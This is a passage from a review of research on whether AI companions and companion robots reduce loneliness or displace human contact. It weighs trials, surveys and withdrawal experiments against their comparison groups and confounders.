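*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) closely resembles the trial imagined in the background section, which compared a companion with a word-puzzle app. It randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. Everyone also had two interviews with the same researcher, so both groups got the same human attention. Of the 183 participants, 155 finished.

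Loneliness on the 20-item UCLA scale did not differ significantly between the groups at any point, and neither did a broader measure of social health. But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, and assuming the same spread of scores as in the Shiraz study, a comparison of final loneliness scores has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Replika could therefore have reduced loneliness as much as an ordinary befriending scheme does, or increased it by a similar amount, without the trial detecting it.

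The one difference between the groups was that, after one and two weeks, the Replika users expressed a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company (about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.5 in the word-game group). This difference had gone by day 21. If loneliness works like hunger, as Cacioppo proposed, a companion that satisfied it should have reduced this wish. But participants weren't asked whose company they wanted, so some of them may have been thinking of Replika.

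Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their interactions with friends and family, but their social health scores were not linked to how humanlike they found it. People who like a chatbot may be inclined to speak well of its effects, which is a good reason to prefer a questionnaire about people's lives to one about the product.

Many people fill ten idle minutes with games like Wordle, though few choose between such a game and a companion. The games may also have helped the control group, since many families compare their Wordle scores every morning. If so, a companion that did as well as the games would also have helped its users.

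### No app

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the benchmark because its control group was a waitlist. The researchers recruited 486 undergraduates at three American institutions in autumn 2024 and gave a random half of them Flourish, a wellbeing app built around a chatbot called Sunnie. The rest carried on with whatever support their college already offered. Students answered three questions from the UCLA scale at the start and every two weeks for six weeks.

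Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on and students settled in, but slightly faster among those with the app. If the loneliness figures convert in the same way as the trial's figures for positive mood, the extra fall was roughly 0.15 standard deviations over the six weeks, about half the benchmark.

Even this small effect is uncertain, because its p-value was 0.04, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and loneliness was one of about a dozen outcomes. Depression, anxiety and stress did not improve. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises it and holds shares in it. The three who collected the data had no such ties, and the team published its data and registered its hypotheses in advance.

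It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from Sunnie's companionship. Students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, and it prompted them to pay someone a compliment or have a meaningful conversation with another person. Cachia and colleagues suspect that these actions explain part of the result. A weekly text message with the same suggestions might have worked just as well, and an app that encouraged students to stay in and chat might not have worked.

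### Other versions of the AI

Two large four-week trials gave every participant an AI. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. 404 Media reports that some uses at first seemed to ease loneliness, but that people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign how much each person used it, and lonely people may have had more free time for it, so this part of the result is no better than a survey at showing cause and effect.

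*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,026 British adults chosen to resemble the national population. Each talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm, chatty and eager for a relationship. They also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or politics, and whether the AI could remember previous chats.

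People liked the warmer versions more and felt better right after talking to them, though both advantages shrank over the month. By the end, people who had talked to warm versions had no better emotional or social health than people who had talked to cold ones. The difference in social health was 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.13, which rules out a sizeable effect of warmth on this measure.

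Kirk and colleagues combined loneliness and social connectedness into one measure, using a version of the Lubben scale for connectedness. If the warm versions made people feel less lonely while they saw less of their friends, the two changes could cancel out in the combined score.

A warm version of the AI also made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and keener to seek AI companionship in future. Among all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern was more common with a warm version than a cold one, by about one person in every 20.

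None of this shows whether the AI was better than nothing. In a trial where everyone uses AI, any effect that the versions share drops out of the comparison:

warm − cold = (warm − no AI) − (cold − no AI)

Suppose a widow in a trial comparing two versions of an AI companion would score 52 for loneliness with either one. The measured difference would be zero. If she would have scored 55 with no AI, both versions helped her by 3 points, and if she would have scored 49, both harmed her by 3 points. The trial can't distinguish these cases, even with more participants. Participants' improvement over the four weeks wouldn't distinguish them either, because people's loneliness also changes without any AI.

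Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this with a second group of 1,506 people, who had one conversation and then answered the same questions a month later. People who discussed politics with the AI for a month ended with better emotional health than this group, by 0.16 standard deviations, but people who discussed personal matters did not. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations with AI may take up time people could have spent on something that did them more good.

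The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or twenty. Both groups came from the same pool and the researchers adjusted for how people felt at the start, but the groups could have differed in other ways. For example, people who sign up for a month of weekday sessions may have steadier lives. The researchers did randomly assign topics within the four-week trial, and people who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.09 standard deviations). That result is more trustworthy, but it compares two uses of AI rather than using AI with not using it.

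De Freitas and colleagues also compared versions of an AI, in a 15-minute experiment with 1,381 people. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with the caring companion, by 2.1 after a chat with a polite but impersonal assistant, and not at all after a chat with a bot that only did sums, unit conversions and grammar. Feeling heard explained most of the difference. So warmth matters a good deal for how lonely people feel right after a chat, but in Kirk's trial it made no detectable difference to social health after a month.

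### Momentary and lasting loneliness

De Freitas's team found a chatbot as good as a person at reducing loneliness, while Li's team found it no better than a diary. Most of the apparent disagreement goes away once we separate momentary loneliness, which is how lonely someone feels right now, from lasting loneliness, which is how lonely they generally are.

Suppose the widow's loneliness would be 55 all day without a companion. When she chats with one after dinner, it drops to 49, stays there for two hours, and then returns to 55. A researcher could correctly report a reduction of 6 points by asking her as the chat ends, no reduction by asking the next morning, or an average reduction of 0.75 points over the 16 hours she is awake.

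De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt right after chatting. Li and colleagues waited until day 15, after two weeks of chatting, and used a scale of how *often* people feel lonely. The two studies roughly agree where they measured similar things. Li's students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in their journals, and De Freitas's participants seem to have lost the benefit by the next day.

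Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a report on a seminar by De Freitas, says that in his later work a chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did, so the choice of journaling as the comparator doesn't explain the disagreement. Against similar comparators, a chatbot did better when researchers asked about loneliness straight away and no better when they asked after two weeks. The journaling tasks may have differed, but timing is the obvious explanation.

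De Freitas points to two other differences. One is that the student pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, which Metko, who summarised the trial for the newsletter BrainPost, also reports. Meeting first could well have made the later messages mean more. In De Freitas's own experiment, the human partner was an anonymous stranger whom participants would never hear from again. The meeting can help explain why the peer did so well, but not why Sam did no better than a journal, since neither of those groups met a partner.

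He also doubts whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that it did, and that students could resume conversations from days before. Memory may not matter much anyway, since Kirk's team randomised it and found no effect on emotional or social health after four weeks.

The students' surroundings may matter more. A first-year student lives among thousands of people her own age who are also looking for friends, so a chatbot adds little to the company she could find nearby. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's study, accepts that AI companions might be valuable to more isolated people, such as older adults. However, texting a peer did help these students, so they had room to improve even though texting Sam didn't help them.

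Li's trial does not settle how the chatbot would affect isolated people. It is also weak evidence of how a peer would affect them, since the widow would be much harder to match with one than a first-year student would be.

Li calls the chatbot a "digital painkiller" as a criticism, but painkillers are useful. If the widow dreads the hours after dinner, two easier hours every evening are worth having, even if her score on day 15 is unchanged. The evidence doesn't support the further claim that this relief adds up and gradually makes her less lonely. Of these trials, only the one with Flourish found a lasting reduction in loneliness compared with no AI, and Flourish repeatedly prompted students to talk to other people.

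### Who took part and what they expected

None of these trials selected people for being isolated. Participants in De Freitas's week-long study had an average loneliness score of about 37 out of 100 before chatting. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, around 60% were married, living with a partner or dating. Two trials recruited students. Trials in older people come closer to the widow's situation, but most of those tested robots.

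We can't assume that isolated people would benefit more than others, and a product can attract lonely people more strongly than it helps them. De Freitas reports that lonelier participants got more relief, but high loneliness scores also tend to fall further without any help. In Kirk's trial, people with poorer social health found the AI less engaging but were keener to seek AI companionship afterwards.

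Participants also used the AI because researchers told them to, and usually paid them. Assigning people to use it helps establish cause and effect, but it is unlike ordinary use. Ten-minute sessions at a convenient time of day don't test what may be a companion's main advantage, its availability at three in the morning when other people are asleep. Nor do they show how a companion affects someone who talks to it for four hours a night. People who seek out companions may benefit more from them than people who are assigned one, or may come to rely on them more. Testing this requires a different design, such as the experiment that took AI away from existing users.

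The control activities had effects of their own. Sitting in silence made the chatbot look better, while writing in a journal or playing a word game may have made it look worse, so no single correction will work for all the comparisons.

Expectations are harder to deal with, because participants usually know when they are talking to a chatbot and can guess what the researchers hope to hear. De Freitas and colleagues offer two partial answers. Their participants felt less lonely after the chat than they had predicted, so they weren't just confirming their own forecasts, but people who watched YouTube also felt less lonely than they had predicted. In another experiment, with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat, so that participants couldn't guess the purpose from an earlier question. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among people who had talked to the companion and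 36.9 among those who had talked to a bot that only did sums, conversions and grammar. But 15 minutes with a bot that refuses to chat may leave people annoyed, and participants would still know which kind of bot they had been given.

Expectations should matter less when a trial compares two appealing options. Li and her colleagues expected the chatbot to do about as well as a fellow student, so their hopes can't easily explain why it did worse.

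Finally, these trials used old models. De Freitas's first experiment used a version of GPT-3, his week-long study used GPT-4, and Li's trial used GPT-4o mini, which was small and cheap even when new. People now talk to far more capable systems, while fellow students are much the same, so the gap between Sam and a peer could be narrower today. Judging by Kirk's results, greater warmth alone probably won't close it. Better memory, natural speech and livelier humour might, but they might also make the AI harder to stop using.

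None of the trials here answers the daughter's question of whether her widowed mother would be less lonely in three months with a companion than in her ordinary life without one. The trial by Cachia and colleagues has the right kind of control group, but its participants were students with a campus community around them.

| Trial | Comparator | Who took part | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
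| De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | Doing nothing, YouTube, a stranger | 195 adults online, in the four groups compared here | Does a chat ease loneliness straight away, compared with other ways to spend the time? |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Only rating one's loneliness each day | 676 adults online who finished | Do daily chats keep bringing relief for a week? |
| Li and colleagues, two weeks | A one-sentence journal, a fellow student | 296 first-semester students | Should a university give new students a chatbot or pair them up? |
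| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Word games | 183 adults online | Is Replika better for loneliness than another pastime on a phone? |
| Cachia and colleagues, six weeks | Waitlist | 486 American undergraduates | Does a wellbeing app add anything to what a college already offers? |
| Fang and colleagues, four weeks | Other kinds of chatbot use | 981 people | Which ways of using a chatbot are better or worse than others? |
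| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Warmer or colder AI, other topics, no memory | 2,026 British adults | Does making an AI warmer change how its users fare? |

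## Do AI companions reduce contact with people? Longitudinal and withdrawal studies

The widow's daughter also needs to know whether a companion would change how much contact her mother has with other people. Suppose that without a companion, the widow would keep having coffee with a neighbour once a week and phoning her sister twice a week, and would score 55. The companion lowers her score by 3 points if her contact with people stays the same, but each weekly conversation she gives up raises it by 2.

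| Weekly conversations she gives up | Her score with the companion | Compared with 55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 3 points less lonely |
| One | 54 | 1 point less lonely |
| Two | 56 | 1 point lonelier |
| All three | 58 | 3 points lonelier |

The widow gets the same comfort from the companion in every row, so whether it helps her overall depends on how much human company she gives up for it. If companions displace a lot of human contact, critics like Turkle are describing contact that users would really have had, not just an ideal. It is fair to compare companions with the isolation users face today if they displace none.

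Displacement is also easy to miss, as it was when Ruth's son cut back his visits. After the widow gives up two conversations, she would score 59 without the companion and 56 with it, so comparing her with equally isolated women would show a 3-point improvement.

### What else a companion might do

The simplest alternative to the displacement hypothesis is that companions fill time people would otherwise spend alone. If the widow talks to her companion instead of watching a quiz show, she has as much contact with her sister and her neighbour as before.

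More hopefully, people may rehearse with a companion and then find it easier to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a 2026 experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. This is good evidence that AI can lead to human contact, although preparing for one awkward talk is very different from chatting to a companion every night.

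Some users practise with an AI companion for conversations with people, and others use it in place of people. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 users of companion apps. One man whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out practised on a fictional character who resembled her, which helped him organise his thoughts. A young woman said she no longer saw the need for friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions, and about a third had chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation.

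Displacement could also work in several ways. Talking to a chatbot takes time, and it may satisfy the wish for company that would otherwise have sent someone out of the house. De Freitas also suggests that people who feel a companion needs them give it the care they would have given to others. He thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable to this because they have fewer others to look after. If he is right, guilt about leaving the companion should predict withdrawal from people, even among users who get equal comfort from it, but this is still only a prediction.

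Researchers have to measure how much contact users have with other people to tell these accounts apart. That contact should fall if companions displace it, stay the same if they fill empty time, and rise if rehearsing conversation with them helps.

### Why lonely people and companions go together

Suppose a survey finds that companion users are lonelier than other people. At least three causal stories would produce that result (each arrow means "causes"):

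- companion use → less contact with people → loneliness
- loneliness → companion use
- bereavement → companion use, and bereavement → loneliness

Only the first explanation is displacement. The second is reverse causation, in which lonely people seek out companions. The third is confounding, in which something else causes both the loneliness and the companion use. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a man whose partner had died, and who had a celebrity chatbot play his girlfriend because it was as positive as she had been. If he is lonely, her death is a more obvious cause than the chatbot.

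Confounding can hide displacement as well as make it appear where there is none. Freak-Poli and colleagues found that Australians saw more of their friends and relatives after a partner's death. A woman who started using an AI companion the month her partner died might therefore see more people than before, even if the companion was keeping her at home some evenings.

Researchers usually deal with confounding by comparing people who are alike in other respects, such as two women widowed in the same year. But it is hard to know whether they should also compare people with the same number of friends. They should if a woman started using an AI companion because she had few friends, but if using the companion made her lose friends, that comparison would hide the harm.

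### Surveys of users and non-users

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and asked how many relatives and friends each person could talk to about private matters. People with fewer of these close ties were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and told chatbots more about themselves. Both findings fit the idea that isolated people seek out AI companions.

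About 12% of the users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. Their well-being was 0.48 points lower, apparently on a scale from 1 to 7, than that of people who used it as intensively for other reasons. But more intensive use in general went with higher well-being. These results fit poorly with the simplest version of displacement, because an hour with a chatbot takes an hour from other activities whatever its purpose. However, the measure of intensity also included how proud people were of using chatbots, so it is a poor guide to the hours they spent.

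Companionship use was linked to lower well-being about equally among people with small and large networks. If companions made up for a lack of friends, the link should have been weaker among people with few close ties.

In the same survey, having many close ties was associated with higher well-being, but less so among people who used chatbots intensively. Zhang and colleagues connect this to substitution, in which heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of human relationships. But it follows from the same figures that intensive use was associated with a larger gain in well-being among people with few close ties (about 0.36 for each standard deviation of intensity) than among people with many (about 0.14). A defender of companions could cite this as evidence that chatbots help isolated people most. A single survey of users can't show which reading is right.

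Chen, Yang and Chang surveyed both users and non-users in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026). Their sample of 427 people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, China, is much closer to the widow's situation. In the previous three months, 168 of them had turned to AI for company, reassurance or a chance to share their feelings. These users had fewer relatives and friends to rely on than the non-users, but they were less lonely. They averaged 5.0 on a three-question version of the UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, compared with 5.9 for non-users.

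The gap was widest among the most isolated. The table shows the researchers' estimates, adjusted for age, education, health, bereavement and several other differences. Connectedness is the score on the short Lubben scale (0 to 30).

| Connectedness | Loneliness, non-users | Loneliness, users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.7 | 5.1 | −1.6 |
| 16 (median) | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
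| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.3 | 4.7 | −0.7 |

The usual reverse causation, in which lonely people seek out AI, can't explain this result because it would make users lonelier than non-users. Defenders of AI companions would expect this result.

It is hard to believe that a chatbot accounts for the whole gap of 1.6 points, though. That is nearly one standard deviation in this sample and about three times the average effect of social support schemes. If we extend the researchers' straight-line model, a user with no relatives or friends would score about 5.6, which is less lonely than a non-user with a typical network. A more likely explanation is that isolated people who take up AI differ from those who don't. The researchers adjusted for users' better education and greater confidence with phones, but they couldn't adjust for everything. A 75-year-old who lives alone and decides to try a chatbot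 may be more curious, or less depressed, than a neighbour who wouldn't consider it.

The survey also shows why it is hard to adjust for social connectedness. Users were 0.95 points less lonely than similar non-users before the researchers adjusted for connectedness, and 1.24 points less lonely after. The larger figure is the better estimate if small networks led people to AI, but the smaller one is better if AI use shrank their networks, because the larger one leaves out that harm. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's contact with people had changed.

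In this survey, bereavement explains little of the difference in loneliness between users and non-users. People who had lost someone in the past year were 0.86 points lonelier, but they made up similar shares of users (19%) and non-users (17%).

Among the users, loneliness rose with emotional dependence. Chen and colleagues measured dependence on a five-point scale, using statements such as "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI", and each extra point was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. Dependence may make people lonelier, or lonely people may become more dependent.

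### Following people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly can help identify causes, because a cause has to come before its effect. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year.

The study measured loneliness in two ways, with different results. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

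Elizabeth Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that this makes sense because the broader measure reflects a stable part of how people see themselves, which chatbot use is unlikely to change. She may be right, but having two measures and two possible directions also made a chance result more likely. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Chatbot use can come before a rise in loneliness without causing it. A woman whose partner leaves in March might be talking to a chatbot by April and feel loneliest in August because her friends have stopped checking on her.

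Neither measure includes contact with people, so a harmful effect here might not be due to displacement. Someone could see her friends as often as before but feel lonelier because talking to a chatbot reminds her of what she lacks.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, including questions about their contact with people, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After adjusting for initial well-being and current use, they found no clear direct link between earlier use and later well-being. They did find a small indirect link of −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations, depending on how they measured use. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavier users at that point had slightly lower well-being.

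To estimate how much of the link between current chatbot use and well-being could be explained by in-person contact, the researchers multiplied two associations. Using chatbots one standard deviation more intensively was associated with spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Spending one standard deviation more time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being.

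−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is tiny. If scores varied as much as they did among the Shiraz students, 0.02 standard deviations would be about a fifth of a point on the UCLA scale.

It is also uncertain whether the companions caused this pattern. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being, so they can't show that anyone's contact had fallen. A man whose friends had moved away that year would have less contact, more time for chatbots and lower well-being, which would add to this pattern.

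As a check, Zhang and colleagues replaced current use with estimates of use at earlier points in the year. The link with lower well-being remained, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But the link was weaker for estimates closer to the first survey. That could mean companions affect people quickly, or that people turn to them during an unhappy spell.

### Who drops out and who is missing

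Almost two-thirds of the people in the first Character.AI survey did not complete the second, mostly because they had stopped using the website where the researchers had recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were both less likely to return, so heavy users who were doing well were especially likely to be missing. Their absence would make heavy use look worse among those who remained. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, using what they knew about people from the first survey. The correction could not account for later changes, such as a happy user meeting somebody and losing interest in both chatbots and surveys.

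Dropout can also make life satisfaction appear to fall when it hasn't, so an app could seem to make its users unhappy only because the happier ones stopped answering surveys. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first average includes 743 people who did not take the second survey, and they had been more satisfied than those who did.

People who had stopped using chatbots don't make a good comparison group either. The second survey included 108 of them, and the researchers counted their use as zero. Some may have stopped because they found a partner or a new group of friends. If they were happier than the people who kept using them, that wouldn't show that stopping had made them happier.

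The study had no group of people who had never used a companion. Everyone had used Character.AI for at least a month before the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year. If companions mainly displace contact in the first few months, much of the harm would have happened before the first survey, and adjusting for well-being in that survey would remove that harm from the results.

A comparison group of non-users would also show how contact was changing among people without AI companions. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer found that the number of words people spoke aloud each day fell by an average of 338 a year between 2005 and 2019, a total drop of 28% before ChatGPT existed. If the trend has continued, researchers who follow only companion users will probably find that they talk to people less each year, even if the companions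 have no effect. De Freitas notes that the two strongest studies suggesting that AI might replace human socialising, a four-week trial and a 12-month survey, both lack a comparison group without AI.

### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan and colleagues built comparison groups from Reddit posts. They found people who wrote about "my Replika" and took each person's first post in a Replika community as the start of their use. They matched 1,984 of these users with people from three other groups who had posted similar things in the previous year: people who posted in communities about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in communities about voice assistants, and people who did not post about AI assistants. Software then searched a year of posts before and after the start date for signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

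Compared with all three groups, Replika users came to write more posts that the software classed as lonely or suicidal. The difference in the share of posts classed as lonely was about half a percentage point.

The changes within each group make the loneliness result less alarming. Lonely language rose by only 0.03 on the researchers' measure among Replika users, while it fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the other three groups. If the comparison groups show what would have happened without Replika, then Replika stopped its users from becoming less lonely. But the matching could have produced the fall. Suppose a Replika user writes ten lonely posts every year. The researchers match him with an Alexa owner who usually writes four but wrote ten last year, during a divorce. This year, the Alexa owner goes back to four and the Replika user writes ten again. Replika then seems to have caused six extra lonely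 posts when it had no effect. This is regression to the mean, and a comparison group doesn't correct for it if only one group was having an unusually bad year.

That can't fully explain the suicidal language, which rose among Replika users themselves. Grief-related language also rose compared with the chatbot and voice-assistant groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that companions may help people express grief, but bereavement could equally have led some users to Replika. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out life events of this kind as an explanation.

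It is also uncertain when people started using Replika, because they may use it for months before they post about it. Some may have joined a Replika community because something had gone wrong. Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature in early 2023, near the beginning of the period studied, which distressed many users. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the loss of a companion, or of the version people were used to.

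### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The strongest evidence that AI can displace human contact comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages.

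Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That is about 1 point on the UCLA scale, using the standard deviation from the Shiraz sample, or a third of the average effect of social support schemes. People in the two-week group also reported more in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and more support from friends and family. They did not clearly spend more time socialising over the whole period, but the difference between the groups grew as the two weeks went on. Their emotional state and general well-being did not improve.

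People who gave up AI socialised more and worked about as much as before. Because they were assigned at random, reverse causation and bereavement could explain this only by chance. The result also counts against the theory that AI's main effect is to save people time that they then spend with friends, since giving it up should then have reduced socialising.

About 8% of participants said they had turned to other people for help or interaction they would normally have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or talking through ideas with colleagues. Others said they had spent less time on their devices or paid more attention during conversations. About 42% said their social lives had improved, and a similar share noticed little or no change.

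Dropout, payment and participants' expectations could all have affected the size of the effect. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. The money might have cheered people up, but then their emotional state should have improved too. Participants also knew what they had given up, and those who blamed technology for their loneliness may have expected to feel better.

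The benefit did not depend on how much time people usually spent with AI each day, which is surprising if AI simply takes up time people would otherwise spend together. The benefit was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become more embedded in people's routines over time. For example, someone who has asked ChatGPT for recipes for three years may have lost the habit of calling her mother about them, even if each question takes only a minute.

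Most participants did not use AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers also did not select people for being isolated. The experiment is good evidence that an AI assistant can displace some human contact, but it doesn't show how much an AI companion displaces. A companion competes more directly with friends, so it might displace more. But many participants had colleagues and relatives to turn to when ChatGPT was unavailable, and an isolated person might have turned to nobody.

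To take part, people also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Somebody who relies on an AI companion every evening might refuse, so an experiment like this would tend to miss the people who stand to lose most.

### Taking AI away and introducing it

Taking away an AI companion doesn't return people to the life they had before it. So if people become less lonely when they give one up, that doesn't mean that starting to use it made them lonelier by the same amount.

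Suppose the widow scored 55 before she got her companion and 52 with it. Her daughter takes it away, and the widow misses it badly and scores 58 for the first two weeks, then returns to 55. A two-week experiment would put the companion's benefit at 6 points, when it was only 3.

Some users grieve when a chatbot changes. De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts that found more sadness and signs of poor mental health after Replika removed erotic roleplay than after OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In both cases, people who had described the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to express poor mental health and to want the old version back. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that such attachment can begin within a month.

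Withdrawal experiments can also make AI look more harmful than it is. People who agree to give up AI for two weeks may treat it as a project, like giving up alcohol in January, and make a special effort to see their friends that few would keep up for a year. An experiment could instead miss lasting damage that displacement has already done. If the widow's neighbour stopped inviting her for coffee last year, two weeks without the companion won't bring the invitations back.

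In the ChatGPT experiment, the effects of removing AI did not simply reverse when people were free to use it again. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also reported using AI less, although usage data from about half of the original participants did not clearly confirm this. Perhaps some of them had got back into the habit of asking people for help. But about 29% of the original participants did not answer this last survey, so the lasting benefit is less certain than the immediate one.

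Zhao and colleagues point out that experiments like theirs may become more necessary as people who have never used AI become harder to find. That is less of a problem for research on isolated older people, many of whom have never used an AI companion.

### The contact that isolated people could lose

Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have no other food, but shouldn't replace a better diet. So she accepts the "better than nothing" argument for people who have no better alternative.

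Displacement could still harm such people, even though they have little contact to lose. The widow has only three conversations a week, but each may matter more to her than one of thirty would to a student. Someone who is rarely invited anywhere also has to arrange much of her own company, and the conversations she arranges herself are the easiest to let go. A weekly call from a volunteer will probably continue after she starts using a companion, because the volunteer makes it, but she may stop calling her sister.

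The ChatGPT experiment suggests that researchers should also look at the practical questions people ask. A woman who lives alone may have no close friends left but still ring her nephew when the boiler stops working and ask the pharmacist whether she can take two tablets together. If an AI companion answers both questions well, she loses two conversations that neither she nor a researcher may have thought of as company.

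## Social robots in elder care: what they were compared with

Researchers have tested companion robots mainly on older people who live alone or in care homes, so these trials come much closer to the widow's situation than trials with students or people who use ChatGPT at work. The first trials of robot pets took place more than a decade before ChatGPT existed. Researchers have compared the robots with alternatives ranging from a living dog to nothing.

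### A living dog, a bus trip and a switched-off seal

Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008), in *Animal-Assisted Therapy and Loneliness in Nursing Homes*, randomly assigned 38 residents to weekly half-hour visits from a living dog, the same visits from Sony's robot dog AIBO, or no visits. After eight weeks, both kinds of visit had reduced loneliness compared with no visits, by about the same amount.

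AIBO may have been as good as a real dog, or residents may simply have liked having a visitor, since somebody had to bring each dog and take it away again. A fourth group, visited by a person with no dog, would have tested the second explanation. The groups were also small. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) reports 13 residents in the robot group and 13 in the group without visits. If scores vary and drift as assumed for the earlier trials, comparing two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 6 points on the UCLA scale, so the living dog could have been several points better without the trial detecting it.

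In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) used a harder comparator, residents' usual activities, such as bus trips. For 12 weeks, 20 residents of a New Zealand care facility had two sessions a week with Paro, a furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it or talk to it, while another 20 did the usual activities. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) report a 7.0-point gap in loneliness between the two groups.

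This result counts against Sharkey and Sharkey's suspicion that robot pets do well only because residents' ordinary days are so dull. The trial suggests that sessions with Paro, the robot seal, helped residents more than their usual activities did. But residents also talked to each other about the seal, so some of the benefit may have come from the other people in the room.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, separated the effect of Paro's robotic features from the effects of having the seal and of staff attention. They studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, assigning whole homes rather than individual residents to each group. Some homes gave residents Paro for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. Others gave them the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest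 continued with usual care. Nobody led the sessions, so residents with a working seal got no more staff attention than those with a switched-off one.

Compared with usual care, the working seal brought more pleasure and less agitation in video recordings. Compared with the switched-off seal, its only clear advantage was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. The trial didn't measure loneliness, but the same design could be used for it. Suppose residents averaged 50 on the UCLA scale with usual care, 47 with the switched-off seal and 46 with the working one:

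working seal − usual care = (working seal − switched-off seal) + (switched-off seal − usual care)

−4 = −1 + −3

Without the switched-off seal for comparison, evaluators would credit the robot with the whole 4-point gain, though 3 points came from having something soft to hold. Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, quotes Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist who worked on the New Zealand trial, as putting Paro's price at around $3,000 to $5,000. The difference matters to a care home with a budget, because the same money could buy every resident a soft toy.

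"Usual care" also varies widely between homes. Lavin, Lesage and colleagues (2022), in *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness*, planned to compare a talking humanoid robot called Grace with usual care for 74 lonely residents in Canada. They deliberately chose homes with plenty of group activities and family visits, so they regarded usual care as an active control. The same robot would probably look better in a home where residents spent the afternoon watching television. The trial never took place, and its registry entry, Lady Davis Institute's *Humanoid Robot vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness*, lists it as withdrawn.

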